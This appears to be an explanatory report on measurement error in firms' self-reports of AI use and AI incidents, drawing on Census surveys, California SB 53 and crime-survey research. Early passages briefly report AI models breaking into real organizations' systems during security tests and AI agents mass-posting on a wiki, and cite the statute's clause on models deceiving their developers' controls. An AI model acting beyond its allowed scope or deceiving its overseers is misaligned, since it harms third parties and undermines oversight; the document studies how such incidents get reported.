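# Measurement error in organizations' self-reports of AI incidents and AI use

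## What organizations are asked to report about AI, and how answers go wrong

Measurement error is the difference between a respondent's answer and the true answer. Survey researchers have studied it for decades, mostly in surveys of households. It matters for AI because governments and researchers rely largely on firms' own answers to learn how widely firms use AI and how often AI systems cause harm. Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, though each law and database has its own definition.

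Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% reported using it from December 2025 to May 2026, after the Bureau broadened the question's wording in November. The survey is meant to be easy to answer. In a draft of the form, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2024), the Bureau tells firms that estimates are acceptable and contrasts the survey with fuller ones that typically need company records.

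California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, works differently. Companies that train the largest AI models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition has four branches:

- access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), without authorization, where death or injury results;
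- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

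In a survey, the Bureau chooses which firms to ask and asks them all the same question about a fixed period, called the reference period. It collects both "yes" and "no" answers, so it can calculate the share of firms that answered "yes". Under a reporting duty, a developer files a report only when something has happened, and nobody files a "no". If a developer files nothing, there may have been no incident, nobody may have noticed one, or someone may have noticed one and decided it did not count. California's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer cannot miss it for an incident it has not discovered.

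Both instruments still depend on people inside the organization. Someone has to notice the event or the use of AI, remember it or find it in a record, decide that it falls under the question or the statute, and agree to disclose it.

An organization can fail to notice an AI incident even when it has a full record of it. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. The earliest cases dated to April. Anthropic found them only when a similar disclosure by its rival OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, and the two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed either. The review missed a set of transcripts, which staff identified in August while assembling material for an outside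 investigator. In September, Anthropic reported that this set contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months despite a full transcript on file. A much wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

An organization's classification of an incident can also change. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). By September it had concluded that the models' behavior was misaligned. OpenAI had a different classification problem that month, after outside researchers found roughly 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* recounts that the company had treated the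 episode as misalignment. Hugging Face, the victim of an earlier break-in by OpenAI models, had instead followed a conventional security-incident procedure. OpenAI said that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). The Next Web objected that the company had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known of the wiki episode for weeks and kept it hidden, which would be a failure of disclosure, the last stage.

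None of these accounts describes a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage, so on a plain reading, most or all of the episodes would fall outside California's definition. The break-ins are still clearly AI incidents in the broad sense.

### The four steps of an answer

In 1984, Roger Tourangeau proposed what is now the usual account of how people answer survey questions. It has four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, judging whether that information meets the question, and reporting an answer. Willimack and Nichols (2010), in *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys*, adapted it to organizations after group interviews with reporting staff at 30 large American companies. They added three earlier steps (the company forms records, somebody picks a respondent, and the respondent decides how much priority the request deserves) and one later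 step, in which the company releases the data. They caution that they hand-picked the companies. The interviews can therefore reveal kinds of error but not how common each kind is.

Unclear wording causes errors at the first step. The Census Bureau uses "establishment" for a business presence at one physical location, but some of the companies took it to mean a whole division. Staff also used the mailing label to decide which part of the company to report on, so after a merger the form might cover only one of the merged firms. When the accountants who filled in the forms were unsure of a term, they assumed it had its accounting meaning. "Artificial intelligence" has no accounting meaning to fall back on, and two managers could reasonably disagree about whether a spam filter counts. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus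 definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition includes near misses, and a firm that leaves those out will report fewer incidents than a firm with the same experience that counts them.

The main danger at the retrieval step is recall decay, the falling chance that a person remembers and reports an event as time passes. *Respondent strategies for recall of crime victimization incidents* also ties recall to an event's salience, which depends on how rare it was, what it cost or brought in, and whether its consequences continue. A two-week reference period leaves little time for forgetting, but routine use of an AI feature is easy to forget. People are likely to remember a serious accident but may forget a near miss that someone quickly fixed.

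An organization's report also depends on what the person answering for it knows. Survey researchers call anyone who answers on behalf of others a proxy respondent, and proxy ignorance is the error that arises when this person does not know what the others did. At the companies Willimack and Nichols visited, government forms mostly went to a central financial reporting group. Many of its members had held their posts for two years or less, and managers sometimes gave a survey to a new employee as training. A new employee can look up the payroll, because companies keep records that management, regulators or accounting standards require, but an employee's use of a chatbot may leave no such record. Proxy ignorance probably produces mainly omissions, though a manager who has paid for AI licenses that nobody uses could report use that did not happen.

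Respondents also have to judge when something happened, and misdating it is called telescoping. Forward telescoping moves an older event into the reference period, which inflates the count. For example, a firm might have tried an AI tool five weeks ago but report that it did so in the last two weeks. The usual remedy is bounding, in which the interviewer uses an earlier interview or a record to exclude events from before the period. *Telescoping error in recalled food consumption* (2022) reports a randomized test of bounding in Addis Ababa. Some households had two visits, the first marking the start of the period, while others had a single visit with no such marker. Reported food consumption was 16% higher in the single-visit group (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 25.9). That figure can't be assumed to hold for companies' reports about AI, but the mechanism is general.

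Companies also make their own kinds of mistakes about reporting periods. Willimack and Nichols found that when a survey's dates did not match the company's records, staff tended to pick a date that suited the records. Staff also used the previous form as a guide to the next one. This keeps answers consistent, but it repeats old mistakes and makes it easy to overlook a changed question. AI use spreads so fast that a "no" copied from the previous form could be out of date within months.

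In the last step, reporting, respondents can shift their answers toward what they think others will approve of, which is called social desirability bias. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, focusing on studies that could check individual answers against a benchmark. They warn that common remedies sometimes fail by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive. The direction of the bias in reports of AI use is not obvious in advance, because a firm may want to look modern to its investors and cautious to its clients. With incidents, organizations mostly face pressure not to report.

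The person who fills in an organization's form may not have the final say. At the companies Willimack and Nichols studied, senior staff often reviewed forms before release and reconciled them with public filings so that outsiders saw a consistent picture. The companies gave mandatory surveys priority over voluntary ones, and some refused voluntary surveys altogether. But a regulator that can compel reports can usually also punish, and Wei and Heim argue that the prospect of fines would deter people from reporting voluntarily to the same agency. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which removes one reason to withhold information, but the regulator still reads the reports.

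The four-step model explains memory errors better than motivational ones. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, acknowledges that the model neglected motivational and social sources of error, and recommends adding two ideas to it. One is satisficing, in which respondents settle for an answer that is good enough. The other is that an interview is a conversation with its own social rules.

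### Sampling error and non-response

The errors above are all in answers that somebody gave. Weisberg's *The Total Survey Error Approach* distinguishes measurement error from three other kinds. Sampling error arises because a survey reaches only some of the population, and a different sample of firms would have given a somewhat different result. Non-response error arises when the firms that do not answer differ from those that do, for instance because businesses with no interest in AI throw the questionnaire away. Coverage error arises when the sampling list leaves out part of the population, such as firms founded last month.

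A larger sample reduces sampling error but not measurement error. If managers do not know what their staff are doing, surveying ten times as many of them will produce the same wrong estimate with more apparent precision. A published margin of error usually reflects only sampling error. Statisticians can design surveys that estimate the other components of error, but *Total survey error* notes that this is often a large burden and that most surveys do not attempt it.

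A reporting duty that applies to every large developer has no sampling error. But it makes non-response hard to distinguish from measurement error, because a developer that ignores the law and one that overlooked an incident both submit nothing.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the reported share

Two numbers describe how well a yes-or-no question works. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true cases that the question records, and specificity (Sp) is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. The terms are familiar from diagnostic testing, but *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) also applies them to self-reports, using the example of people who misremember whether they had a disease.

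Let p be the true share of firms that use AI and p* the share that say they do. The "yes" answers come from users who answer correctly and from non-users who answer wrongly. Adding the two groups gives the formula derived in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

p* = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms use AI, which is close to the Census figure, and that a survey has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% (both values are invented). Of the 200 users, 160 say yes and 40 say no. Of the 800 non-users, 5%, or 40, say yes. The survey therefore counts 200 users, which is the right number, even though 80 firms gave the wrong answer and a fifth of the firms counted as users do not use AI.

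The errors cancel only at that particular share. Suppose the true share is 60% in one industry and 5% in another, with the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The reported shares would be 50%, which is too low, and 8.75%, which is too high. Any difference between two groups or two years is multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.75, so a real rise of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.5.

Anyone who knows both numbers can run the formula backwards:

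p = (p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The correction breaks down when Se equals 1 − Sp, because users and non-users are then equally likely to say yes and the answers carry no information. In practice, Se and Sp have to be estimated from another source, such as a comparison with software logs, and they may vary between firms. A manager in a company of 20,000 probably misses more AI use than the owner of a shop with three employees, and a single correction applied to both would be wrong for each.

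### Rare incidents and common use

The reported share is too high when false cases outnumber missed ones, and too low when missed cases outnumber false ones. Documentation for a statistical package from the Bristol Vaccine Centre describes a specificity threshold above which the reported share is an underestimate. The threshold can also be written in terms of the true share, p, with the errors balancing when p equals (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Se) + (1 − Sp)]. A survey overstates the share when p is below this value and understates it when p is above.

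Suppose a survey has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, so one non-case in a hundred produces a false "yes". The balance point, where false "yes" and false "no" answers are equal in number, is a prevalence of just under 5%. The table applies these invented values to 10,000 firms, first for an incident that one firm in a thousand has had, then for AI use in an industry where four firms in five use AI.

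| | Rare incident | Common AI use |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10 | 8,000 |
| True cases reported | 8 | 6,400 |
| True cases missed | 2 | 1,600 |
| False "yes" answers | about 100 | 20 |
| Reported share | 1.08% | 64.2% |
| True share | 0.1% | 80% |

For the rare incident, the survey overstates the frequency nearly elevenfold, and only about 7% of the firms that report one have had one. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls this share the positive predictive value, the probability that a positive result is true. Perfect recall would only change the count from 108 to 110, while cutting false answers from one in a hundred to one in a thousand would bring it down to 18. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) also identifies specificity as the limiting factor in estimating low shares generally. A survey of AI incidents therefore needs a tight definition and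 a follow-up question about what happened, because a few respondents who misread the question or report an old event as recent can outnumber the genuine cases.

The priorities reverse when AI use is common, because the 20 false answers are negligible next to the 1,600 omissions. It is then more useful to find a respondent who knows what the staff do and to word the question so that it brings forgettable uses to mind. The Census Bureau's 17% to 20% falls between these two situations, and without estimates of the question's sensitivity and specificity, we can't tell whether that figure is too high or too low.

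Mandatory reporting has some protection against false positives that a tick-box survey lacks. A report filed in California must give the date of the incident, a short description and the reasons it qualifies, and the Office of Emergency Services reviews developers' reports, so officials may catch a mistaken one. If a developer never reports an incident, officials must rely on someone else to report it, and the statute allows members of the public to do so.

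## Telescoping and forgetting in the US crime victim survey

The National Crime Victimization Survey asks Americans about crimes committed against them, whether or not they told the police. It is probably the best-studied survey of incidents, and much of the research on it concerns memory. The Census Bureau has run the interviews for the Justice Department since 1973, when the survey was called the National Crime Survey. *The National Crime Survey* (Lehnen and Skogan, 1984) collects the internal papers that explain its design.

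In the 1970s, interviewers visited about 60,000 addresses every six months for roughly three years, each time asking about the previous six months. From the second visit on, they reminded people of the incidents reported last time and did not count those again, a method called bounding. First visits had no earlier interview to compare with, so the Bureau left them out of its published figures, although they made up a seventh of all interviews.

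The six-month reference period was a compromise. Anthony Turner, a Census Bureau statistician, wrote in 1976 that a one-month period would have been conceivable with an unlimited budget, and that the realistic alternatives were three or twelve months. Interviewing 60,000 households twice a year took 120,000 interviews, twice as many as a twelve-month period would have needed.

### Why older events get counted

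Dating errors move more events into the reference period than out of it, even if people are as likely to guess too early as too late. *Telescoping is not time compression* (1989), which drew on an experiment in which psychologists dated past colloquia, attributes this to errors growing with the age of the event. People are therefore more likely to misdate an event from eight months ago into a six-month reference period than to misdate one from four months ago out of it. No events can enter from the recent end of the period, because later events have not happened yet.

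Respondents may also tend to include doubtful cases. Seymour Sudman and Norman Bradburn argue in NORC's *Response Effects in Surveys* (1974) that people who are unsure would rather give too much information than too little. They compare this to crop surveys in which workers counted plants on an unclear boundary as inside the plot. The overstatement was worst on small plots, where a larger share of the plants are near an edge. A short reference period has the same weakness because a larger share of incidents fall near its boundaries.

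### Household repairs, 1960–61

John Neter and Joseph Waksberg measured telescoping and forgetting in an experiment for the Census Bureau, published in 1964. Interviewers asked households about home repairs and alterations over the previous one to six months, with and without bounding.

For a one-month period, people in unbounded interviews reported 40% more repair jobs than people in bounded ones and 55% more spending, though the spending figure has a standard error of 17 percentage points. Some of the gap may be due to conditioning, because people in the bounded group had been interviewed before and may have learned that reporting fewer jobs makes for a shorter interview. Neter and Waksberg therefore gave a second set of estimates that assumes conditioning took place, which lowers the excess to 15% for jobs and 39% for spending. Telescoping inflated the one-month figures in both sets of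 estimates, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Unbounded interviews covering six months gave a total number of jobs only 0.6% above the bounded benchmark (assuming no conditioning), but only because large errors in opposite directions nearly canceled out. The number of jobs costing less than $10 was 20% below the benchmark, while the number costing $20 to $99 was 21% above it. People had apparently forgotten many of the small jobs and remembered some of the larger ones as more recent than they were.

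Sudman and Bradburn later estimated rates of forgetting from the same experiment. The rate was 0.15 a month for jobs under $100 and zero for larger jobs. They suspected that a major alteration stays in view and keeps reminding the household of it. The estimates rest on very few data points, but the contrast between small and large jobs is plausible and recurs in other studies.

### Interviewing known victims

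Bounding can reveal events that respondents wrongly include, but to find the ones they leave out, researchers need a list of events they know took place. The crime survey's designers obtained such lists from the police in Washington, Baltimore and San Jose, then interviewed the victims. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Crime Surveys* (1987), one purpose of these record checks was to find the most effective reference period.

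The San Jose check is the most informative of the three on this question. Researchers drew 620 victims from police reports for 1970, spread across the months of the year and five types of crime. In January 1971, interviewers who did not know where the names came from asked these people about crimes during 1970. They managed to interview 394, of whom 292, or 74%, mentioned the crime in the police file. The U.S. Department of Justice published the results in 1972:

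| Type of crime | Victims interviewed | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 104 | 90% |
| Larceny | 84 | 81% |
| Robbery | 80 | 76% |
| Rape | 45 | 67% |
| Assault | 81 | 48% |

People probably don't forget assaults more readily than thefts, so the victim's relationship to the offender better explains why victims mentioned a smaller share of assaults. They mentioned 75% of violent crimes by strangers, 58% of those by people they knew, and 22% of those by relatives (4 cases out of 18). Turner suggested that some victims kept quiet on purpose and that others did not regard an attack within the family as a "crime", and a shorter reference period would not fix either problem.

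The time since a crime made little difference to whether victims mentioned it. The Department calculated that about 74% did so, whether it counted crimes from the last three months, the last six months or the whole year. Victims' memory of dates faded much faster. For crimes one month before the interview, 67% of victims mentioned the crime and put it in the right month. This fell to about 55% for crimes two or three months before the interview, and to about a third for older crimes.

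These results probably overstate the survey's accuracy. Everyone in the sample had a crime on file with the police, and dealing with the police may make an event easier to remember. More than a third of the sample never gave an interview, mostly because the interviewers could not find them. The check did not measure false reports, so it estimates the survey's sensitivity but not its specificity. Everyone was asked about the same twelve months, so the Department could only infer how a question about a shorter period would have performed.

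### What bounding removed from the crime survey

Once the survey was running, its statisticians Linda Murphy and Charles Cowan compared households at new addresses, which had no earlier interview, with those at returning addresses for five quarters in 1974 and early 1975. Reported rates of personal crime averaged 44% higher at new addresses, and rates of property crime 40% higher. The excess was 66% for attempted burglaries but 32% for completed ones. This might mean that people misdate minor events more, but Murphy and Cowan found no consistent pattern by the value of the loss and left the question open.

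The comparison has two flaws, which bias it in opposite directions. The survey follows addresses, so when a family moves out, interviewers meet a new family they have never interviewed. Such families, together with households missed at the previous round, made up about 13% of the supposedly bounded group but reported 24% of its crimes. Including these households makes the measured effect of bounding too small, although people who have just moved may also suffer more crime.

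Conditioning makes the effect of telescoping look too large. In 1977, Henry Woltman and John Bushery reported that rates of personal crime fell by 7% between the second and third interviews, when the amount of telescoping should have changed little. If conditioning caused a similar drop between the first and second interviews, telescoping would account for an excess of about 33% in personal crime, rather than 44%. The drop between the first two interviews could have been larger, but Murphy and Cowan judged that conditioning explained much less of the gap than telescoping did.

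The Bureau of Justice Statistics later stopped discarding first interviews and now includes them in its estimates, using a bounding factor to scale down the number of crimes reported in them. In a presentation on this adjustment, the research institute RTI International (2014) described the existing factor as a single overall ratio. It noted that 15% to 20% of later interviews in each wave may still be unbounded, and that the first interview typically uses a different mode from the later ones, so a simple ratio mixes several effects. RTI proposed separate adjustments for telescoping, fatigue and interview mode. It also listed serious crimes as likely to be telescoped more, which does not fit well with Murphy and Cowan's result for burglaries. If telescoping varies with the type of crime, a single ratio will correct some rates too much and others too little.

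### How much do people forget within six months?

Bounded interviews still miss the events that people forget, and the number missed has been hard to estimate. In 1975, Woltman, Bushery and Carstensen compared what people reported about the same calendar months after different delays. They found 262 personal crimes per 1,000 people when they used only reports about the month just before the interview, but 162, or 38% fewer, when they used reports about all six months.

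Forgetting could explain the whole difference, but people may also remember events as more recent than they were. Within the six months, this raises the count for the latest month without changing the total. When the three statisticians removed this shift with a mathematical model of telescoping, the decline disappeared. That agrees with the San Jose result, but they had no independent records to test the model against. An unbounded six-month period overcounts personal crime by 31%, a figure that comes directly from data. The model implies that an unbounded one-month period would overcount it by 106%.

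*Respondent strategies for recall of crime victimization incidents* describes experiments with reference periods of three, six and twelve months, in which Bushery (1981) found that reported victimization fell substantially as the period lengthened. This drop alone does not prove that people forget, because a longer period also dilutes the effect of telescoping. *Evaluation of a 12-Month Reference Period* raised both forgetting and telescoping as issues when a switch to twelve months was being considered for the crime survey, which would have saved money on interviews.

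I would put more weight on the evidence for telescoping than on any particular rate of forgetting.

Unbounded interviews produced excess reports in both the repair experiment and the crime survey, but estimates of forgetting range from almost none to a large loss, depending on the event.

### A simple model of recall

The two errors can be combined in a small model. Suppose that memory fades at a constant rate b, so that a person recalls an event from t months ago with probability e^(−bt). If events occur evenly over a reference period of T months, averaging this probability over the period gives the share that people still recall:

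share recalled = (1 − e^(−bT)) / (bT)

Telescoping adds older events to the reported total. If respondents include k months' worth of them in a T-month reference period, this raises the reported total by k/T of the true total.

This example assumes a survey of firms that together have 10 AI incidents a month. It also assumes that b is 0.1 a month and that the firms wrongly include half a month's worth of older incidents, or five. The last two values are invented, since nobody has measured either for AI incidents. The percentages in the table are shares of the incidents that actually happened in the period.

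| | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Recalled | 9.5 (95%) | 25.9 (86%) | 69.9 (58%) |
| Older incidents added | 5 (50%) | 5 (17%) | 5 (4%) |
| Total reported | 14.5 (145%) | 30.9 (103%) | 74.9 (62%) |

The same five old incidents inflate a one-month count by half but barely affect a twelve-month count, while forgetting mainly reduces the twelve-month count. An unbounded survey can therefore overcount when its period is short and undercount when it is long. The true number is 120 incidents a year, but multiplying the one-month result by 12 would give 174, and the twelve-month survey would find 75.

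The three-month total is about right only because the errors offset each other. Firms forget roughly four of the 30 incidents, and five of the 31 they report happened before the three-month period. Perfect bounding would remove those five and leave an undercount of 14%. For a one-month period, it would turn an overcount of 45% into an undercount of 5%.

Forgetting also changes the mix of reported incidents. If b were 0.02 for serious accidents and 0.3 for near misses, firms would recall 89% of a year's accidents but only 27% of its near misses. An analyst who took the answers at face value would greatly underestimate how common near misses are relative to accidents.

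The assumption of a fixed half-month of telescoping is crude. It would roughly double the count for a two-week period, the length the Census Bureau uses when it asks about AI use, but people probably date such recent events better than that. In Sudman and Bradburn's model, telescoping grows slowly with the length of the period. Their forgetting term depends on the length of the whole period, whereas the formula above uses the age of each event, so their estimates of b cannot be inserted into it directly.

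Their model also includes a constant for events that the respondent never knew about or will not disclose. They estimated it from a study comparing households' reported purchases with a department store chain's records. The constant was 0.9 for furniture and major appliances but only 0.5 for car supplies and servicing. The person interviewed was usually the housewife, and her husband or someone else in the household often bought things for the car without her knowing. Similarly, a manager answering for a whole company may not know about all of its AI incidents or AI use.

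### What carries over to organizations

None of these measurements comes from organizations. The crime survey originally had a separate part for commercial establishments, but the government dropped it, and the San Jose check excluded commercial victims. Telescoping and forgetting probably affect organizations' reports too, though the percentages may differ.

The biggest difference is that organizations keep records. In their review of earlier studies, Sudman and Bradburn found that consulting records generally prevents telescoping, because records are dated, but does little to reduce omissions. Prompting people with specific examples helps them remember forgotten events but may also lead them to report more events from before the survey period. A firm that logs every AI incident and checks the log before answering should therefore make few dating errors, and forgetting should hardly matter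 for incidents in the log.

Many incidents may never reach a log, though. *Availability of Respondent Provided Financial Records to Supplement Self-Reports of Household Expenditures* (Stringer, Edgar and colleagues, 2016) notes that people often cannot provide records for everything a survey asks about. Firms' records also have gaps, for example around chatbot use. Consulting records does not guarantee a correct answer either. In a Dutch study cited in NORC's review, 47% of people who consulted their records gave the correct balance of their savings account, compared with 31% of those who did not.

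Organizations also lose knowledge of incidents when staff leave, a problem that households mostly avoid. If only one employee knows about each unrecorded incident and 2% of employees leave every month, the monthly rate of loss in the model rises from 0.1 to 0.12, and the share recalled over twelve months falls from 58% to 53%. The loss could be far more abrupt if a company closed the team that ran the system. Turnover may also lower the count by reducing telescoping, since a new manager cannot misdate an incident that nobody told them about.

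A company with a new respondent is like an address with new tenants, except that the previous respondent's form may still be on file. A survey agency could send that form with the new questionnaire and ask the company to report only incidents that are not already on it. This would bound the answers even though the respondent had changed. But if the previous respondent left out an incident, the new one could still report it with the wrong date.

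Records and bounding do not help if nobody has recognized the incident, as with the break-ins by Anthropic's models. In Sudman and Bradburn's terms, this failure corresponds to a low constant rather than a high rate of forgetting, so asking more often would not have revealed the incidents sooner.

Asking more often could even make reporting worse. If every "yes" leads to a page of further questions, a firm may learn to answer "no", as some crime survey respondents seem to have done. The crime survey asks all its screening questions before it requests details of any incident. This keeps people from learning partway through the list that a "yes" brings more questions, but they know it by the next interview, six months later.

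## US surveys of AI use at work: what is asked and who answers

According to the Census Bureau, 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which a group of economists runs online, 41% of workers said they used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video on request. And 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI, according to senior executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared the three surveys, which differ in almost every respect:

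| | Census Bureau | RPS | Atlanta Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the business use AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks? | Do you use generative AI for your job? | Does the firm use any of seven kinds of AI? |
| Who answers | Someone at the firm | The worker | A senior executive |
| What the percentage counts | Firms | Workers | Workers, according to what their employer does |
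| Responses | About 20,000 per survey | 5,000 to 6,000 | 1,032 |
| Late 2025 | 18% | 41% | 78% |

Sampling error is far too small to explain these gaps. Even the Atlanta Fed's figure, which comes from the smallest sample, has a margin of error of only about three percentage points if one ignores the weights. Non-response is harder to rule out. The Census survey is voluntary (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*), and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about one firm in ten answered it last winter. But most of the questions are about topics such as revenue, staffing and prices, so a firm's interest in AI probably has little effect on whether it responds.

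The Census and RPS figures have both risen in 2026. The Census figure has reached 25.0%, and 28.2% of businesses expect to use AI within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The RPS figure was 45.2% in May (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). In a Gallup poll from the third quarter, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). The share of employees counted as AI users in this poll is therefore more than three times as high if the threshold is a few times a year rather than daily.

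### The change of wording in November 2025

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. A plumbing firm that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could honestly answer "no". In November the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes the change.

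Almost all of that jump must come from the change in wording. A government shutdown interrupted the survey for only six weeks. Under the old wording, the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, so six more weeks would have added about half a point. The U.S. Census Bureau also kept its methods and weights the same.

Before finalizing its new AI questions, the Bureau ran two rounds of cognitive tests, in which researchers ask a small number of people to explain how they understand a draft question. The tests ended in June 2025. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by the same five economists, reports that the Bureau's testing and expert feedback were consistent with firms reading "producing goods or services" narrowly. On that reading, a firm that used AI only in its marketing or accounts would not have reported that use.

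Whether those firms made an error depends on what the Bureau wanted to know, and accounts of this differ. Bick and colleagues think the Bureau meant the original question more broadly. Allen, drawing on a 2024 paper by Census researchers, describes its wording as conservative, intended to capture only significant use. The Bureau itself now contrasts the uses covered by the old question with simple tasks like drafting emails. The 10% figure could have been about right if the aim was narrow, but if it was broad, the old question captured at most 10 of every 17 firms that the new one does, a sensitivity of no more than 59%.

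The old wording also distorted comparisons between industries. Allen's figures imply that the reported rate of AI use rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. The rate in professional services was therefore nearly five times that in manufacturing before the change, but less than three times afterwards. A likely reason is that a consultancy sells its analysis and can count AI used for analysis as production, while a factory may use AI mostly in the office.

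The gap in reported AI use between large and small firms grew after the Census Bureau changed the wording of its question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Bureau's data. In September 2025, about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI, close to the rate for much smaller firms. Under the new wording, the rate for these large firms was about 30% by February 2026 and about 41% by October, compared with 23% for firms with one to four employees. Large firms are more likely to have separate marketing, personnel and IT departments, so the old question, which asked only about production, left out more of what they do.

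In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, this time because of an executive order. The Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and gives new examples, such as coding, pricing and customer service. The new name might discourage some respondents from reporting use, while the more concrete examples might prompt others to report it, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

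So far, the data show no visible break at the name change. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the Census data, puts the healthcare rate at 24.6% in the last survey under the old name and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two under the new one. Comparing surveys twelve weeks apart is more informative, because they normally go to the same panel of firms. The twelve-week increases were 2.4 and 2.6 points for the two surveys under the new name, within the range of 1.8 to 3.2 points for the six surveys before them.

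### What the European survey suggests

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates an annual survey that asks firms whether they use any of eight specific AI technologies and, if so, for what purposes. In early 2025, 20% of EU firms used at least one of the technologies. Among those firms, 35% used AI for marketing and sales, the most common purpose, and about 21% used it for production, which is 4% of all EU firms.

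Bick and colleagues estimated what the Census Bureau would have found if it had asked firms about AI use for any business purpose, not just in production. They based the estimate on European data, in which countries where more firms use AI in production also have more firms using it for any purpose, with a correlation of 0.86. In early 2025, 7% of American firms reported using AI in production, which on the European pattern would correspond to 34% for any purpose. When the Bureau broadened its question that November, 17% of firms reported using AI, half the projected rate.

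The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but Bick and colleagues found a similar gap after excluding those firms from the American data. They suggest three other explanations. Eurostat's list of technologies may bring more uses to mind than the Census Bureau's one general question. European firms report whether they currently use a technology, while American firms report use in the last two weeks. Eurostat also specifies who should answer, and the Census Bureau does not.

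The projection may also be too high. It assumes that a "yes" to the old American question meant the same as a "yes" for production in Europe. European firms could report marketing, accounting and production separately, but American firms had only one question, and some may have answered "yes" because of a customer-service chatbot or an office tool. If so, the American 7% already included some of the uses that the projection adds.

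Another weakness is that the comparison extrapolates beyond the European data. By October 2025 the American production rate had reached 10%, above the highest European rate in the data, Sweden's 9%. The St. Louis Fed calculates that the European pattern would then imply a rate of 45.4% for any purpose, which widens the gap to 28 points. I treat the comparison as evidence that the new question still misses some AI use, but not as a measurement of how much.

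### Asking about specific technologies and functions

The Census Bureau has twice added a longer set of questions about AI. In the winter of 2023–24 it asked about 18 technologies, and two years later it asked about 15 business functions. Both supplements found higher rates of use than the standard question, according to the St. Louis Fed. However, they asked about the past six months instead of the past two weeks, so some of the difference could come from firms that had used AI earlier in the six months but not in the last two weeks. Sending the same list to two random groups of firms, with different reference periods, would separate the effect of the longer period from the effect of the longer list.

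The later supplement also asked about tasks done by employees. Bonney and colleagues found that last winter, 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, while 23% reported that their workers used it for tasks such as writing, searching for information and analyzing documents. So at least 5% of all firms reported AI use by workers but not by the business. The actual share is probably higher, because some firms reported business use but no use by workers.

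The people answering for these firms evidently knew about the AI use, so ignorance can't explain the gap. More likely, many of them did not count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by "the business". Different reference periods might explain some of the gap. But the result suggests that a survey should ask about employees' tasks separately instead of expecting managers to include them.

A list has drawbacks too. Firms cannot report technologies that are not on it. Until 2025 the European list had no item for AI that generates pictures, video or sound, so a firm that used nothing else would have counted as a non-user. A list also gives non-users more chances to say "yes" by mistake. Suppose that each of eight items has a specificity of 99%, and that mistakes on different items are independent. The chance that a non-user correctly answers "no" to all eight is then

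0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92

About 8% of non-users would therefore be counted as users. If 80% of firms were really non-users, this would add about six percentage points to the reported rate. Some firms probably make several of these mistakes, which would reduce the effect. Even so, a higher rate from a longer list is not necessarily more accurate.

The U.S. Census Bureau estimated that its second AI supplement would take 20 minutes to complete and planned to run it for only one cycle of the survey.

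### Weighting firms by their number of workers

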